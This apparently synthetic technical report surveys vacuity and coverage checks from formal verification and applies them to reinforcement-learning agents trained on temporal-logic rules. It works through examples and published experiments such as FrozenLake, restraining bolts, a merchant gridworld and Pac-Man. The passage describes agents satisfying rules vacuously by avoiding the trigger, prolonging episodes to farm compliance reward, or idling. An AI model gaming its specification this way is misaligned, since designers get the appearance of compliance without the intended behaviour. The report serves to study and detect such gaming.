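# Vacuity and Coverage Checks for Reinforcement Learning Task Specifications

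## Background on vacuity, coverage and temporal-logic objectives

The rule "every request is eventually granted" holds in any system that never receives a request, even if the granting mechanism doesn't work. Researchers in formal verification, who prove that systems meet written specifications, call this vacuous satisfaction. A system satisfies a specification vacuously when some part of the specification makes no difference to whether it is satisfied. Vacuity checks test for this problem, while coverage checks test for specifications that constrain too little of what the system does.

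Vacuity and coverage checks come from model checking, a family of methods that exhaustively check whether every possible execution of a mathematical model of a system meets a specification. If an execution violates the specification, the model checker returns it as a counterexample, but most tools give no further information when the specification holds. *Sanity checks in formal verification* (Kupferman, 2006) describes a growing awareness that a positive result also deserves suspicion, because the model or the specification may contain mistakes.

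Specifications of the same form now serve as objectives in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards it collects. An agent rewarded for satisfying the request rule can either grant the requests that arrive or behave so that none arrive. The "if" part of a conditional rule is its antecedent, or trigger. Once the trigger occurs, what the rule demands is an obligation, which the agent discharges by meeting the demand. An antecedent-avoiding policy satisfies the rule by keeping the trigger from occurring. This report examines how far checks that engineers developed for circuits can expose such policies.

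### Traces and temporal operators

A trace is a step-by-step record of which basic facts, or atomic propositions, hold during an execution. In the running example the propositions are req (a request is present) and grant (a grant is present). Linear temporal logic, LTL for short, extends ordinary logic with operators that range over the steps of a trace:

- G ψ ("always"): ψ holds at the current step and at every later one.
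- F ψ ("eventually"): ψ holds at the current step or at some later one.
- X ψ ("next"): ψ holds at the following step.
- ψ₁ U ψ₂ ("until"): ψ₂ holds now or later, and ψ₁ holds at every step before that.

The request rule becomes G(req → F grant), which means that whenever there is a request, there is a grant at that step or later.

LTL was originally defined over infinite traces, which suit systems that run indefinitely, such as circuits. A learning agent usually acts in episodes that end, so *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026), a single-author preprint that audits learned policies for vacuity, uses LTL over finite traces (LTLf). A trace is a sequence l₀, …, l_H of sets of propositions, where H is the last step. The operators keep their meanings, except that "later" now means "later, up to and including H". Bacchiani uses a strong next operator, which requires a following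 step to exist, so X ψ is false at the last step whatever ψ is.

Some formulas also change meaning when traces are finite. Over infinite traces, G F grant requires infinitely many grants. Over finite traces, it requires only that grant hold at the last step, H, because only a grant at that step can satisfy F grant there, and the same grant satisfies F grant at every earlier step. This is a two-line derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem. The equivalence matters below because G F grant is one of the two formulas that a vacuity check of the request rule produces.

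### Vacuity changes the formula

Beatty and Bryant described the simplest case in 1994 under the name "antecedent failure". For some years, engineers mostly checked for it by hand. According to Armoni, Fix and colleagues in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, they wrote extra formulas to confirm that the preconditions of their specifications occurred, and the commercial tool FormalCheck searched for triggering conditions that were never enabled. These checks work for triggers that somebody thinks to check, but they miss other parts of a formula that don't affect the result, and a long specification may have many parts.

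Beer and colleagues gave the first formal definition of vacuity in 1997. In a system that satisfies a formula φ, a subformula ψ does not affect φ if the system still satisfies φ no matter what formula replaces ψ. The system satisfies φ vacuously if at least one subformula of φ does not affect φ. The definition captures the intuition but is awkward to apply directly, since there are infinitely many replacements to try. Beer and colleagues' method handled only a limited class of specifications.

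Kupferman and Vardi (2002), in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, extended the check to a much wider class of temporal formulas, including LTL. Their method uses the polarity of each occurrence, meaning each single appearance of a subformula. An occurrence is positive if it stands under an even number of negations and negative if it stands under an odd number. Making a positive occurrence true at more steps can only help satisfy the formula φ, so the hardest replacement to satisfy is false for a positive occurrence and true for a negative one. The vacuity check for an occurrence verifies the strengthened formula, which is φ with that occurrence replaced by the harder constant. One further run of the model checker is enough to cover the infinitely many possible replacements, because a system that satisfies the strengthened formula also satisfies φ with any other replacement, while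 a failure shows that the occurrence matters.

Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, work both replacements for a request rule, with acknowledgments in place of grants. An implication hides a negation, so it helps to write the rule as G(¬req ∨ F grant). The occurrence of grant is under no negation and has positive polarity. Replacing it with false leaves F false, which no trace can satisfy, and the strengthened formula reduces to

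G ¬req,

"there is never a request". A system that satisfies this formula satisfies the original rule without any help from its grants. The occurrence of req stands under one negation, so its polarity is negative and the replacement is true. The strengthened formula is then

G F grant,

under which grants must keep coming whether or not anyone asks. A system that grants on every clock tick passes this version, and in such a system the requests are idle. That is a different finding from the first, and perhaps a less worrying one, though a designer who meant grants to respond to requests would want to know about it.

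The opposite substitution replaces the occurrence with the constant that makes the formula easier to satisfy, giving a weakened formula. Both weakenings of the request rule are trivially true, because the implication holds at every step when grant is set to true or req is set to false.

A witness is a trace that satisfies the formula but not its strengthened version, so the occurrence under audit matters on that trace. For grant, a witness is a trace that satisfies the rule and contains a request, which Kupferman and Vardi call an "interesting witness". The table shows the results of applying the definitions by hand to five four-step traces under finite-trace semantics. A dash marks a step where neither proposition holds.

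| Trace | G(req → F grant) | G ¬req (grant made false) | G F grant (req made true) | Occurrences that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| –, –, –, – | holds | holds | fails | req |
| –, req, grant, – | holds | fails | fails | both |
| –, req, –, grant | holds | fails | holds | grant |
| grant, grant, grant, grant | holds | holds | holds | neither |
| req, –, –, – | fails | fails | fails | the question does not arise |

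The silent trace in the first row fits the pattern of antecedent avoidance. Grant is idle, and the rule holds only because there are no requests. The behaviour in the third row looks as responsive as in the second, but the check finds req idle. This is a side effect of finite time and occurs only because the grant falls on the last step. An audit of such a rule's trigger on finite episodes can therefore give a verdict that depends on where the episode stops.

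Replacing one occurrence at a time can miss vacuity when a subformula appears more than once. One occurrence may be positive and another negative, and then no single constant makes the formula hardest to satisfy. Armoni and colleagues use the example G(p → p), which is true of every system and does not depend on p. Replacing the first p with true gives G p, and replacing the second with false gives G ¬p. A system in which p is sometimes true and sometimes false fails both, so the check reports that each occurrence matters. Armoni and colleagues instead replace every occurrence of p with the same fresh variable and require the formula to hold for all possible patterns of that variable along the trace. They prove that this definition agrees with the simple replacement when all occurrences of a subformula have the same polarity. The request rule mentions each proposition once, so the simple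 replacement suffices for it.

Ball and Kupferman note that detecting vacuity in LTL is in the same complexity class as model checking, and that the number of replacements to try grows linearly with the length of the formula. They also extend the check to testing, where an engineer runs the system on a chosen set of inputs instead of verifying it for all of them. An occurrence then counts as idle only if the strengthened formula holds on every trace in the test set. If no test contains a request, the system may be unable to receive one, which Ball and Kupferman call strong vacuity, or the tests may have been badly chosen, in which case more tests would settle the question. Exhaustive verification avoids this ambiguity, but anyone who judges an agent from a sample of its episodes faces it.

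At IBM, Beer and colleagues found that about 20% of specifications typically held vacuously when engineers first checked a new hardware design, and that every such case revealed a genuine fault in the design, the specification or the environment. Later papers on vacuity often quote this figure, but it is based on one company's experience with new hardware designs, which have many errors, and is not an estimate for software or trained agents.

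The environment, which IBM's list mentions, can by itself make a rule pass vacuously. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, consider the case in which the environment controls the requests and never issues one. The rule then holds whatever the system does, so even a broken system would pass. A vacuity check flags the pass but does not show whether the system or the environment caused it.

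### Coverage changes the system

A specification can be free of vacuity and still permit much bad behaviour because rules are missing. Coverage checks address this problem. Software testers have long measured coverage by which parts of a program their tests execute. That measure does not transfer directly to model checking, because a model checker may visit every reachable state, even those irrelevant to the specification. Early work on coverage in model checking therefore borrowed from mutation testing, in which testers plant small faults in a program and check whether the tests detect them. In the sense that Ball and Kupferman report, a specification covers a state if changing the value of a variable in that state makes the system violate the specification.

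As an illustration not drawn from the literature, suppose a controller has three states: idle, where neither req nor grant holds; waiting, where req holds; and granting, where grant holds. It always moves from waiting to granting and then back to idle, so it satisfies G(req → F grant), and does so non-vacuously as long as requests arrive. Switching grant off in the granting state leaves the next request unanswered and violates the formula, so the specification covers that state. Switching grant on in the idle state does not violate the formula, so the specification does not cover the idle state with respect to grant. This shows the designer that the specification doesn't forbid a grant that nobody requested. That omission might not matter for a printer queue, but it would for access to a locked room.

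Kupferman's survey relates vacuity and coverage checks, which both repeat the verification on a mutated input. Vacuity checks mutate the formula, while coverage checks mutate the system. A mutation that leaves the verdict unchanged is a bad sign, because it means that part of the specification is idle (vacuity) or that part of the system's behaviour is unconstrained (coverage). Kupferman concludes that results about one check can often be applied to the other. In *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance*, Kupferman, Li and Seshia (2008) went on to study mutations of finite-state systems in general.

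Neither check is redundant, despite the symmetry. Ball and Kupferman point out that a specification and a system often have different structures, so engineers can exercise every element of the system while leaving elements of the specification unexercised. A single system can still fail both checks, as one that never receives a request does. It fails the vacuity check because it satisfies the strengthened formula G ¬req. It fails the coverage check because switching grant on or off in any state does not break the rule, so the specification covers no state with respect to grant.

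### Policies, monitors and the product

Applying these ideas to a learning agent requires a model of the agent's environment, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). The finite-horizon MDP that Bacchiani uses consists of sets of states and actions, a distribution over initial states, a number of steps H, a reward function and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. A labelling function L gives the atomic propositions that hold in each state, and a temporal formula can refer to the environment only through these labels. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state and at each time step. Running the policy from start to finish generates an episode, and the sequence of labels of the states visited is the episode's trace. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest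 expected total reward.

A temporal formula does not fit directly into this scheme, because the current state may not show what happened earlier. For example, when an agent is in an empty corridor, there may or may not be an earlier request that has not been granted. A monitor, which is an automaton, solves this problem by reading the trace one step at a time and tracking what the specification still requires. The request rule needs only two monitor states, "clear" and "owing". A label that contains grant moves the monitor to clear, a label with req but not grant moves it to owing, and any other label leaves it unchanged. The trace satisfies the rule exactly when the monitor is clear after step H. Bacchiani obtains the monitor states by progression, which rewrites the formula after each label into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy. For the request rule, the remaining formula is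 the original rule in the clear state, and the original rule together with F grant in the owing state.

The product MDP combines the two, so that each of its states is a pair (s, q) of an environment state and a monitor state. On this enlarged process one can compute the satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a trace generated by the policy satisfies the formula. Let μₜ(s, q) be the probability of being in the pair (s, q) at step t. Then

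μₜ₊₁(s′, q′) = Σ μₜ(s, q) · π(a | s, q, t) · P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over all s, q and a for which reading the label L(s′) moves the monitor from q to q′. For the request rule, the satisfaction probability is the total of μ_H(s, clear) over all s. Bacchiani stresses one detail of this construction. The monitor must read the label of the state in which the agent actually arrives, not of the state it leaves, or the product gives wrong answers when the environment is random. With finitely many states and actions the result is exact. In larger problems a researcher has to estimate it from sampled episodes.

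Designers can use a formula in training in several ways. A sparse acceptance reward is given once, at the end of the episode, if the trace satisfies the formula. Acceptance-distance shaping adds intermediate rewards for moving the monitor closer to acceptance, which guide the agent before it first succeeds. A reward machine is an automaton that encodes a task whose reward depends on the history of the episode, and its progress through the task determines the agent's reward. An external monitor runs alongside the learner without changing the reward, and either adds its state to the policy's observations or blocks certain actions, as in shielding. Designers may also keep the formula out of training and use it only to evaluate the finished policy.

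A vacuous pass is weaker evidence of a fault in reinforcement learning than it was in IBM's hardware. A circuit designer has a purpose in mind and checks the design against the formula afterwards, so a vacuous pass suggests that somebody made an error. A training algorithm rewarded for satisfying the formula searches for behaviour that satisfies it. If avoiding the trigger is easier, the search may well end there, even when the model is correct and the rule was transcribed correctly. Avoiding the trigger can also be the desired behaviour. Under the rule "if you spill something, mop it up", a vacuity check will flag a robot that never spills anything, even though that is the robot its owner wanted. The reason a policy avoids the trigger therefore matters more than it did in hardware.

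The second change is that a policy produces a probability distribution over traces, while the classical definition gives a single yes-or-no answer for all of them. Suppose a policy satisfies the request rule in every episode but encounters a request in only one episode out of ten thousand. By the definition of Beer and colleagues, grant is not idle, because that one episode is a witness, although in the other 9,999 the rule would have held whether or not the agent could grant anything. The classical check does not apply to a policy that satisfies the rule in only 93% of its episodes, because the check is defined only for systems that satisfy the formula. A useful check on learned policies has to count the successful traces on which an occurrence made no difference, which requires a probabilistic version of vacuity.

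## Why training can favour policies that never trigger an obligation

A probabilistic measure of vacuity is useful only if training produces policies that avoid triggering obligations. There are three reasons to expect that it does. First, the reward for satisfying a formula is the same whether or not the trigger occurs. Second, an agent that sometimes fails to discharge an obligation risks losing the reward by triggering one. Third, some schemes reward the agent on every step at which it has no outstanding obligation, so it loses reward whenever it takes one on.

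### Indifference

Bacchiani illustrates indifference with FrozenLake, a standard benchmark in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. Two extra labels, act and reset, mark certain cells, and the formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset).

Two paths reach the goal in eight moves and avoid every hole. The first crosses an act cell and later a reset cell, while the second never crosses an act cell. Both have satisfaction probability 1 and the same return. Under the vacuity check, reset is necessary on the first path and idle on the second.

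A learner that collects reward only for satisfaction and for reaching the goal has no reason to prefer either path. The outcome depends on which path it finds first and how the algorithm breaks ties. This may well favour avoidance, because discharging the obligation requires visiting two kinds of cell in the right order. Learners also take random actions to explore. If one action in ten is random and discharging the obligation takes eight correct moves, the agent completes all eight without a random action only 43% of the time. Q-learning, Bacchiani's default algorithm, values each action by the best continuation, so these random actions should stop mattering in the long run. An algorithm that evaluates its own noisy behaviour will value triggering the obligation less for as long as it explores. These are only tendencies, and the measurements below cover how often learners end up on each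 path under different rewards.

### Risk

Suppose the trigger occurs in a share p of episodes, and the policy discharges every triggered obligation in a share d of those. If nothing else can go wrong, the satisfaction probability is

(1 − p) + p·d = 1 − p(1 − d).

If a policy triggers an obligation with probability p and then discharges it with probability d, it satisfies the formula with probability 1 − p(1 − d). Whenever d is below 1, this probability is highest at p = 0. A policy that always triggers the obligation and discharges it 95% of the time satisfies the formula with probability 0.95, while a policy that avoids the trigger without penalty satisfies it with probability 1. The gap grows with the number of obligations in an episode. An agent that meets each of 50 independent obligations with probability 0.99 meets all of them in about 61% of episodes.

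An agent that avoids triggering an obligation because it might fail to fulfil it has solved the problem its designer set. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, describe maximising the probability of satisfying the specification as the standard starting point for learning from LTL. If the agent can avoid the trigger without reducing its chance of satisfying the rest of the specification, and might fail to fulfil the obligation once triggered, a policy that maximises this probability will avoid the trigger.

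Avoidance usually has some cost, such as a detour. If satisfaction pays R and avoidance costs c in task reward, avoiding the trigger is better than always triggering it when

c < R(1 − d).

With R = 100 and d = 0.95, the agent accepts any detour with a penalty below 5. Raising R to 1,000 raises that limit to 50. A designer who responds to violations by increasing the reward for compliance can therefore cause more avoidance, unless the agent also gets better at discharging the obligation. Avoidance may be what the designer wants, as with the robot that never spills anything.

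### Rewards for owing nothing

A reward given at every step can make an agent that always discharges its obligations worse off than one that never triggers any, even when both satisfy the formula with certainty. The two incentives above do not have this effect.

Such rewards are common for tasks that never end, because these tasks have no last step at which to give a sparse acceptance reward. An infinite trace satisfies G(req → F grant) exactly when the two-state monitor is in its clear state infinitely often, so a natural scheme rewards the agent each time the monitor visits that state. To keep the total finite, the designer multiplies a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 − γ per visit makes the largest possible total 1.

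An agent that never requests anything stays in clear and earns

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1.

An agent that alternates between a request and a grant starts in clear, spends the next step in owing, and so on. It collects the reward only at even steps:

(1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ²) = 1/(1 + γ).

At γ = 0.9 this is 0.53. Both agents satisfy the formula with probability 1, but one earns almost twice as much. A discount factor closer to 1 doesn't narrow the gap, because the alternating agent's total falls towards 1/2, the share of time it spends in clear.

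Voloshin and colleagues published an example with the same structure. One action leads to an accepting monitor state that the agent revisits every two steps forever. Another leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits every step, and otherwise to permanent failure. By their formula, the second action has the higher expected reward when α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). They give the threshold as 1/2, which is its limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.9, an agent would accept up to a 47% chance of permanent failure to visit accepting states more often. Under the request rule, an agent might similarly gamble on reaching a place where requests never arise, even though it could have granted every request.

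Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use two discount factors to reduce this distortion. The agent receives 1 − γ_B in an accepting state and nothing elsewhere. Future rewards shrink by γ_B after an accepting state and by γ, which is closer to 1, after any other state. If each request leaves the monitor in owing for k steps before the grant, the agent's total V satisfies V = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B·γᵏ·V, so

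V = (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B·γᵏ).

The table applies this formula to the request rule. Its first two rows use a single discount factor throughout.

| Discount in clear (γ_B) | Discount in owing (γ) | Never requests | Owes for 1 step per request | Owes for 10 steps per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
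| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.999, the alternating agent earns 0.91, well above 0.50, but an agent that needs ten steps to obtain each grant still earns only half as much as one that never makes a request. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy's value equals its satisfaction probability in the limit where both discount factors approach 1 and (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. Before that limit, avoiding requests still earns some extra reward.

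The theorem also concerns only the probability of satisfying the formula. In a finite problem, when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest return maximises that probability. Several policies may achieve the maximum, and for any γ below 1, the one that spends less time with an obligation pending still gets a higher return. Similarly, Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, reward only visits to accepting sets that the agent has not visited recently, and show that their method can learn an optimal policy when the discount factor is sufficiently close to 1. A designer may not know how close that is. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, criticises existing methods because it is unclear how to choose the hyperparameters on which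 optimality depends.

The last row of the table is the "eventual discounting" of Voloshin and colleagues, with rewards rescaled so that the maximum is 1. Time spent outside accepting states does not reduce the return, so the three agents earn the same return. This removes the penalty for triggering and leaves the agent indifferent. However, an agent can still earn reward by idling. If it stays in clear for 100 steps and then leaves a request unanswered forever, it earns 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.63, although it violates the formula. Voloshin and colleagues bound the resulting loss in satisfaction probability by 2·log(1/γ) times the largest expected number of accepting visits that any policy makes on traces that end up failing. If this number is finite, the bound shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

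### Restraining bolts and the travelling merchant

Researchers have seen agents idle for reward in experiments with restraining bolts, a technique that De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019. A restraining bolt adds a list of LTLf formulas to a task that already has its own rewards. Each formula has a reward r and a monitor, and the agent receives r on every step that leaves the monitor in an accepting state, which means that the trace so far satisfies the formula.

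In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan applied the technique to social and legal norms, which are often conditional. Their Proposition 1 concerns a rule of the form G(β → φ), where β is the trigger. If β is false at every step of a trace, each initial stretch of the trace satisfies the rule vacuously, so the monitor stays in an accepting state and the agent collects the reward r at every step. In their experiments, agents prolonged their episodes to collect more of this reward and got stuck in cycles. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), which two of the same researchers wrote for a general audience, gives the example of a car that must stop when there are pedestrians at a crossing. A car rewarded whenever it complies also earns the reward wherever there are no pedestrians, and may learn to prolong its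 journey instead of reaching its destination.

The 2024 work shows with a small example that the designer may be unable to fix this by adjusting r. A merchant gathers wood from a tree and ore from a rock, and carries them to a market. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for unloading it at the market. On the way is a dangerous area where bandits attack. Fighting ends the attack, while attempts to escape always fail. The norm forbids taking wood, G(at_tree → ¬extract), and pays r for every step of compliance. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies that start in the dangerous area:

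- Obey: fight, extract only the ore and take it to market. The value is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
- Ignore the norm: fight, extract both resources and sell both. The value is 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴, since the merchant misses one payment of r when taking the wood.
- Stay: keep trying to escape until the damage reaches its maximum after 15 attempts, at a cost of 50 points. The value is r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

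Obeying beats ignoring the norm only if r > 50 + 100γ⁶. Obeying beats staying only if

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / (γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)).

No value of r works at γ = 0.9, because r would have to be both above 103.14 and below 59.99. Substituting three values of r into the formulas shows what happens instead.

| r | Obey | Ignore the norm | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 401 | 436 | 387 |
| 80 | 596 | 612 | 625 |
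| 110 | 792 | 787 | 863 |

The merchant takes the wood when the reward is small and stays among the bandits when it is large. At r = 80, obedience is the worst of the three policies.

The contradiction depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.8 the same bounds become 76.2 and 123.3, so a reward of 100 would make the merchant obey. Neufeld and colleagues consider changing γ, but object that a designer may already have tuned it for the agent's main task. Their example therefore shows only that reward tuning alone sometimes can't fix the problem.

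Staying earns the merchant more reward because the run lasts fifteen steps instead of ten. The merchant who stays also never reaches the tree and so avoids the trigger, but this adds no reward, since the obedient merchant also collects r on every step. A prohibition like this one leaves nothing to fulfil later, so obeying it at the tree loses no compliance reward. The request rule would be worse in this respect, because its monitor is outside the accepting state while a grant is pending. An agent would therefore lose reward both by making requests and by finishing early.

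### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues responded by reversing the scheme. A normative restraining bolt gives no reward for compliance and subtracts r for a violation. They took the idea from Anderson's approach to the logic of obligation, in which violating an obligation necessarily leads to a sanction. For the rule G(β → α), the bolt monitors the negation, F(β ∧ ¬α), which is true if at some point the trigger β holds and the required condition α does not. The monitor resets after a violation, so the agent is penalised only once for that violation but can still be penalised for later ones.

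The change solves the merchant's problem. At γ = 0.9, obeying is worth 75.4, staying −10.3, and ignoring the norm 143.0 − 0.656r. Obeying is therefore the best policy for any r above 103.14, and r no longer has an upper limit. These values follow from the published formulas without the payments for compliance.

An agent that never triggers the rule still receives no penalty, and neither does one that triggers it and always discharges the obligation, so the agent is still indifferent between the two. If the agent discharges a single obligation with probability d, triggering it incurs an average penalty of r(1 − d), before discounting. The agent will avoid the trigger whenever doing so reduces its return by less than that. A larger penalty therefore makes avoidance more attractive, just as a larger reward for satisfaction did. Penalties remove the reward for idling but leave the other two incentives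 in place.

The method can also penalise an agent that fulfils an obligation with no deadline. Neufeld and colleagues handle duties of the form "after β, achieve α before δ", where the monitor reports a violation only if α has not happened when the deadline δ arrives. The request rule has no deadline, and its negation is F(req ∧ G ¬grant). On a finite trace, this negation holds as soon as there is a request without a grant at the same step, because the trace so far contains no grant after the request. Under their definitions, the agent would receive the penalty at once, even if it obtained the grant one step later. An agent that always obtained its grants one step later would therefore do worse than one that never made a request. They do not discuss this case, which follows from applying their definitions to the request rule. A designer can prevent it by adding a deadline.

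### Avoidance in the later versions

In 2025 the same three researchers published *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, a version that uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to give each norm its own objective. The designer ranks the norms, and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking, which replaces choosing penalties by trial and error. Theorem 1 states that a maximally compliant policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm. A policy that never triggers a conditional norm has zero violations of it, the minimum possible, so the theorem does not rule out avoidance.

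In one of their experiments, an agent complies by doing nothing useful, even though it gets no reward for compliance. On the larger merchant map, every route to the market passes through a dangerous area. With a prohibition on dangerous areas as its only norm, the agent circled near its home until the episode timed out. The prohibition is unconditional, so the agent was avoiding a violation rather than a trigger, but the same behaviour would also avoid triggering any norm that applies only in dangerous areas.

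This affected how Neufeld and colleagues tested a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when the agent has already broken another norm. The obligation required the merchant to give up the goods when attacked in a dangerous area. To test it, they switched on an option that forces the agent towards the market, because otherwise it could get trapped around its home. The 2024 experiment with the same norms also forced the agent forward. In both cases the merchant gave up the goods in the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second. The agent learned the obligation, but the designers had set up the environment so that the trigger would occur.

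Another 2025 experiment added a second norm, which outranked the prohibition on danger and required the merchant to leave home and reach the market before sunset. The merchant left home, crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second, even though the second route offered more resources. The new obligation worked because the merchant could not escape it. Its trigger, being at home, holds at the start of the episode, and the merchant cannot delay the sunset.

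In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler extend the method to neural networks. They object to strict rankings, under which no gain on a lower objective can compensate for any loss on a higher one. If avoiding collisions ranks first, a self-driving car will stay in the garage even when its passenger wants to travel, because any journey carries some chance of a collision. This is the risk incentive with no limit on how much the agent will give up to reduce risk. They replace the strict ranking with a weighted score, in which a large gain on a lower-ranked norm can outweigh a small loss on a higher-ranked one. The score also includes the agent's ordinary reward, so staying in the garage lowers it substantially, but an agent still loses nothing by avoiding a trigger when doing so doesn't affect the task.

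They tested the method in Pac-Man, where the player eats food pellets in a maze and can eat ghosts for a short time after eating a power pellet. One norm, vegan, forbids eating ghosts. Another, hungry, requires the player to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. Its trigger is a score of 0, so it applies from the start, but the player can partly control when the deadline arrives. A game can satisfy both norms only if the score never reaches 100.

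That seems to have happened often with one of the two learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action with a neural network, violated hungry in 41% of games. It ate only 0.09 ghosts per game, so it ate a ghost in at most 9% of games. In about half of all games, then, the player ate no ghost and never reached the deadline. The DQN won 18% of its games and scored 44 on average, compared with 84% and 1,490 for a DQN without norms. Neufeld and colleagues do not draw this inference, and report only that the conflict between the norms proved difficult for the DQN. Their averages are weak evidence of learned avoidance, because they do not show whether the player held back from scoring or ghosts killed it early.

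The other algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy directly. Under the same penalties, it violated hungry in under 4% of games, ate about one ghost per game and won 82% of the time. So the penalties alone did not determine whether the player reached the deadline.

In another experiment, the researchers added a contrary-to-duty norm that requires the player to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. Both agents triggered this obligation. The DQN ate 0.86 ghosts per game and never broke the new norm, while PPO ate 1.10 and broke it about three times in a thousand games. The player could have avoided the obligation by not eating ghosts, but then it would usually have incurred the penalty for violating hungry.

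## What vacuity means for a stochastic policy

We could only guess from the Pac-Man averages how many games ended before the norm's deadline. A vacuity check examines traces one at a time, so it could count those games, but the classical check returns only yes or no, and one witness is enough to change the answer.

### Why one witness proves little

A policy that makes a request in 1% of its episodes and always obtains the grant counts as non-vacuous, just like a policy that makes requests and obtains grants in every episode.

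The 1% may come from exploration. Bacchiani's agents choose a random action with a probability that falls from 0.3 at the start of training to 0.02 at the end. FrozenLake has four moves, so a random choice picks the preferred one a quarter of the time, and at 0.02 the agent departs from its preferred move on 1.5% of steps. It departs at least once in about 11% of eight-move episodes. Some of these departures may take it onto an act cell, so an auditor who tests the agent with exploration still on may find witnesses even when the learned path avoids act.

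Exploration causes a more general problem, because the classical verdict depends only on which traces are possible, not on how likely they are. A policy that gives every action some probability, however small, can produce every trace the environment allows, so all such policies get the same verdict, whatever they have learned. The check requires all traces to satisfy the formula, so it does not apply to these policies in FrozenLake, where a run of unlucky moves can always end in a hole and violate the formula. If an auditor drops this requirement and only looks for a witness, every one of these policies has one.

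Switching exploration off before the audit helps when the environment is deterministic. It doesn't help on slippery ice, where the agent can slide onto an act cell by chance, or with algorithms such as PPO, whose learned policy is itself a distribution over actions. The verdict also depends on how many episodes the audit samples. The policy that makes a request in 1% of episodes will look vacuous in 37% of 100-episode audits, but almost never in 500-episode audits.

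Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, had already used probability in vacuity checking for a different purpose, to rank vacuity reports. Designers were ignoring these reports because many of them were harmless. For example, a traffic light may turn green in rotation whether or not a car is waiting, so the trigger "a car approaches" has no effect. Ben-David and Kupferman rank each report by the probability that the strengthened formula holds on a random computation, in which every proposition is true at every step with probability 1/2. The lower this probability, the more alarming it is that the system satisfies the formula. Over infinite traces, G ¬req has probability 0 and G F grant has probability 1, so a system without requests ranks at the top and one that keeps granting ranks at the bottom. On a finite trace of four steps, the probabilities are 1/16 and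 1/2, which preserves the order.

This ranking helps an auditor decide which occurrence to examine first. An auditor cannot use it to compare two policies, because the random computations come from coin tosses rather than from either policy. Comparing policies requires probabilities over the traces that each policy generates.

### Conditional vacuity

Bacchiani defines such a measure in two steps. Let φ be the formula, ψ the occurrence under audit and φ′ the strengthened formula for ψ. For each trace τ, a relevance indicator I(ψ, τ) equals 1 if τ satisfies φ but not φ′, and 0 otherwise. It therefore picks out the witnesses. The conditional vacuity of ψ under a policy π is then

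V(π) = 1 − Pr[ I(ψ, τ) = 1 | τ satisfies φ ],

where τ is a trace that π generates. In words, the auditor sets aside the failed episodes and asks what share of the successful ones are not witnesses. A value of 0 means that ψ mattered in every successful episode, and a value of 1 means that it mattered in none. The policy that makes a request in 1% of episodes and always obtains the grant scores 0.99 for grant. When a policy always satisfies φ, the classical check calls ψ idle exactly when V is 1, so the classical verdict survives as one end of a scale.

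The restriction to successful episodes matters because a trace can fail φ′ simply by failing φ. Suppose an agent in FrozenLake falls into a hole in 90% of its episodes and reaches the goal without touching an act cell in the other 10%. Resetting mattered in none of the successful episodes, so V is 1. Over all episodes, the strengthened formula for reset holds only 10% of the time, which could wrongly suggest that resetting usually matters. Bacchiani justifies the restriction on the grounds that a policy should not count as non-vacuous merely because it usually fails.

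V is undefined if the policy never satisfies φ, because there are no successful episodes to examine. Setting V to 1 would make a failing policy look like one that avoids its obligations, and setting it to 0 would suggest that the policy had exercised them. Bacchiani treats such a policy as failing to satisfy the formula and does not check whether it is vacuous. If a policy succeeds once in a thousand episodes, V is defined but describes only those rare successes, so it should be reported with the satisfaction probability.

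### The two FrozenLake paths

The FrozenLake formula is

F goal ∧ G ¬hole ∧ G(act → F reset),

and the two eight-move paths both satisfy it. Bacchiani works out the check for reset. The table extends it by hand to the other three propositions, on the assumption that neither path ends on a reset cell.

| Occurrence | Replaced with | Strengthened formula | V, path through act and reset | V, path avoiding act |
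|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | false | unsatisfiable | 0 | 0 |
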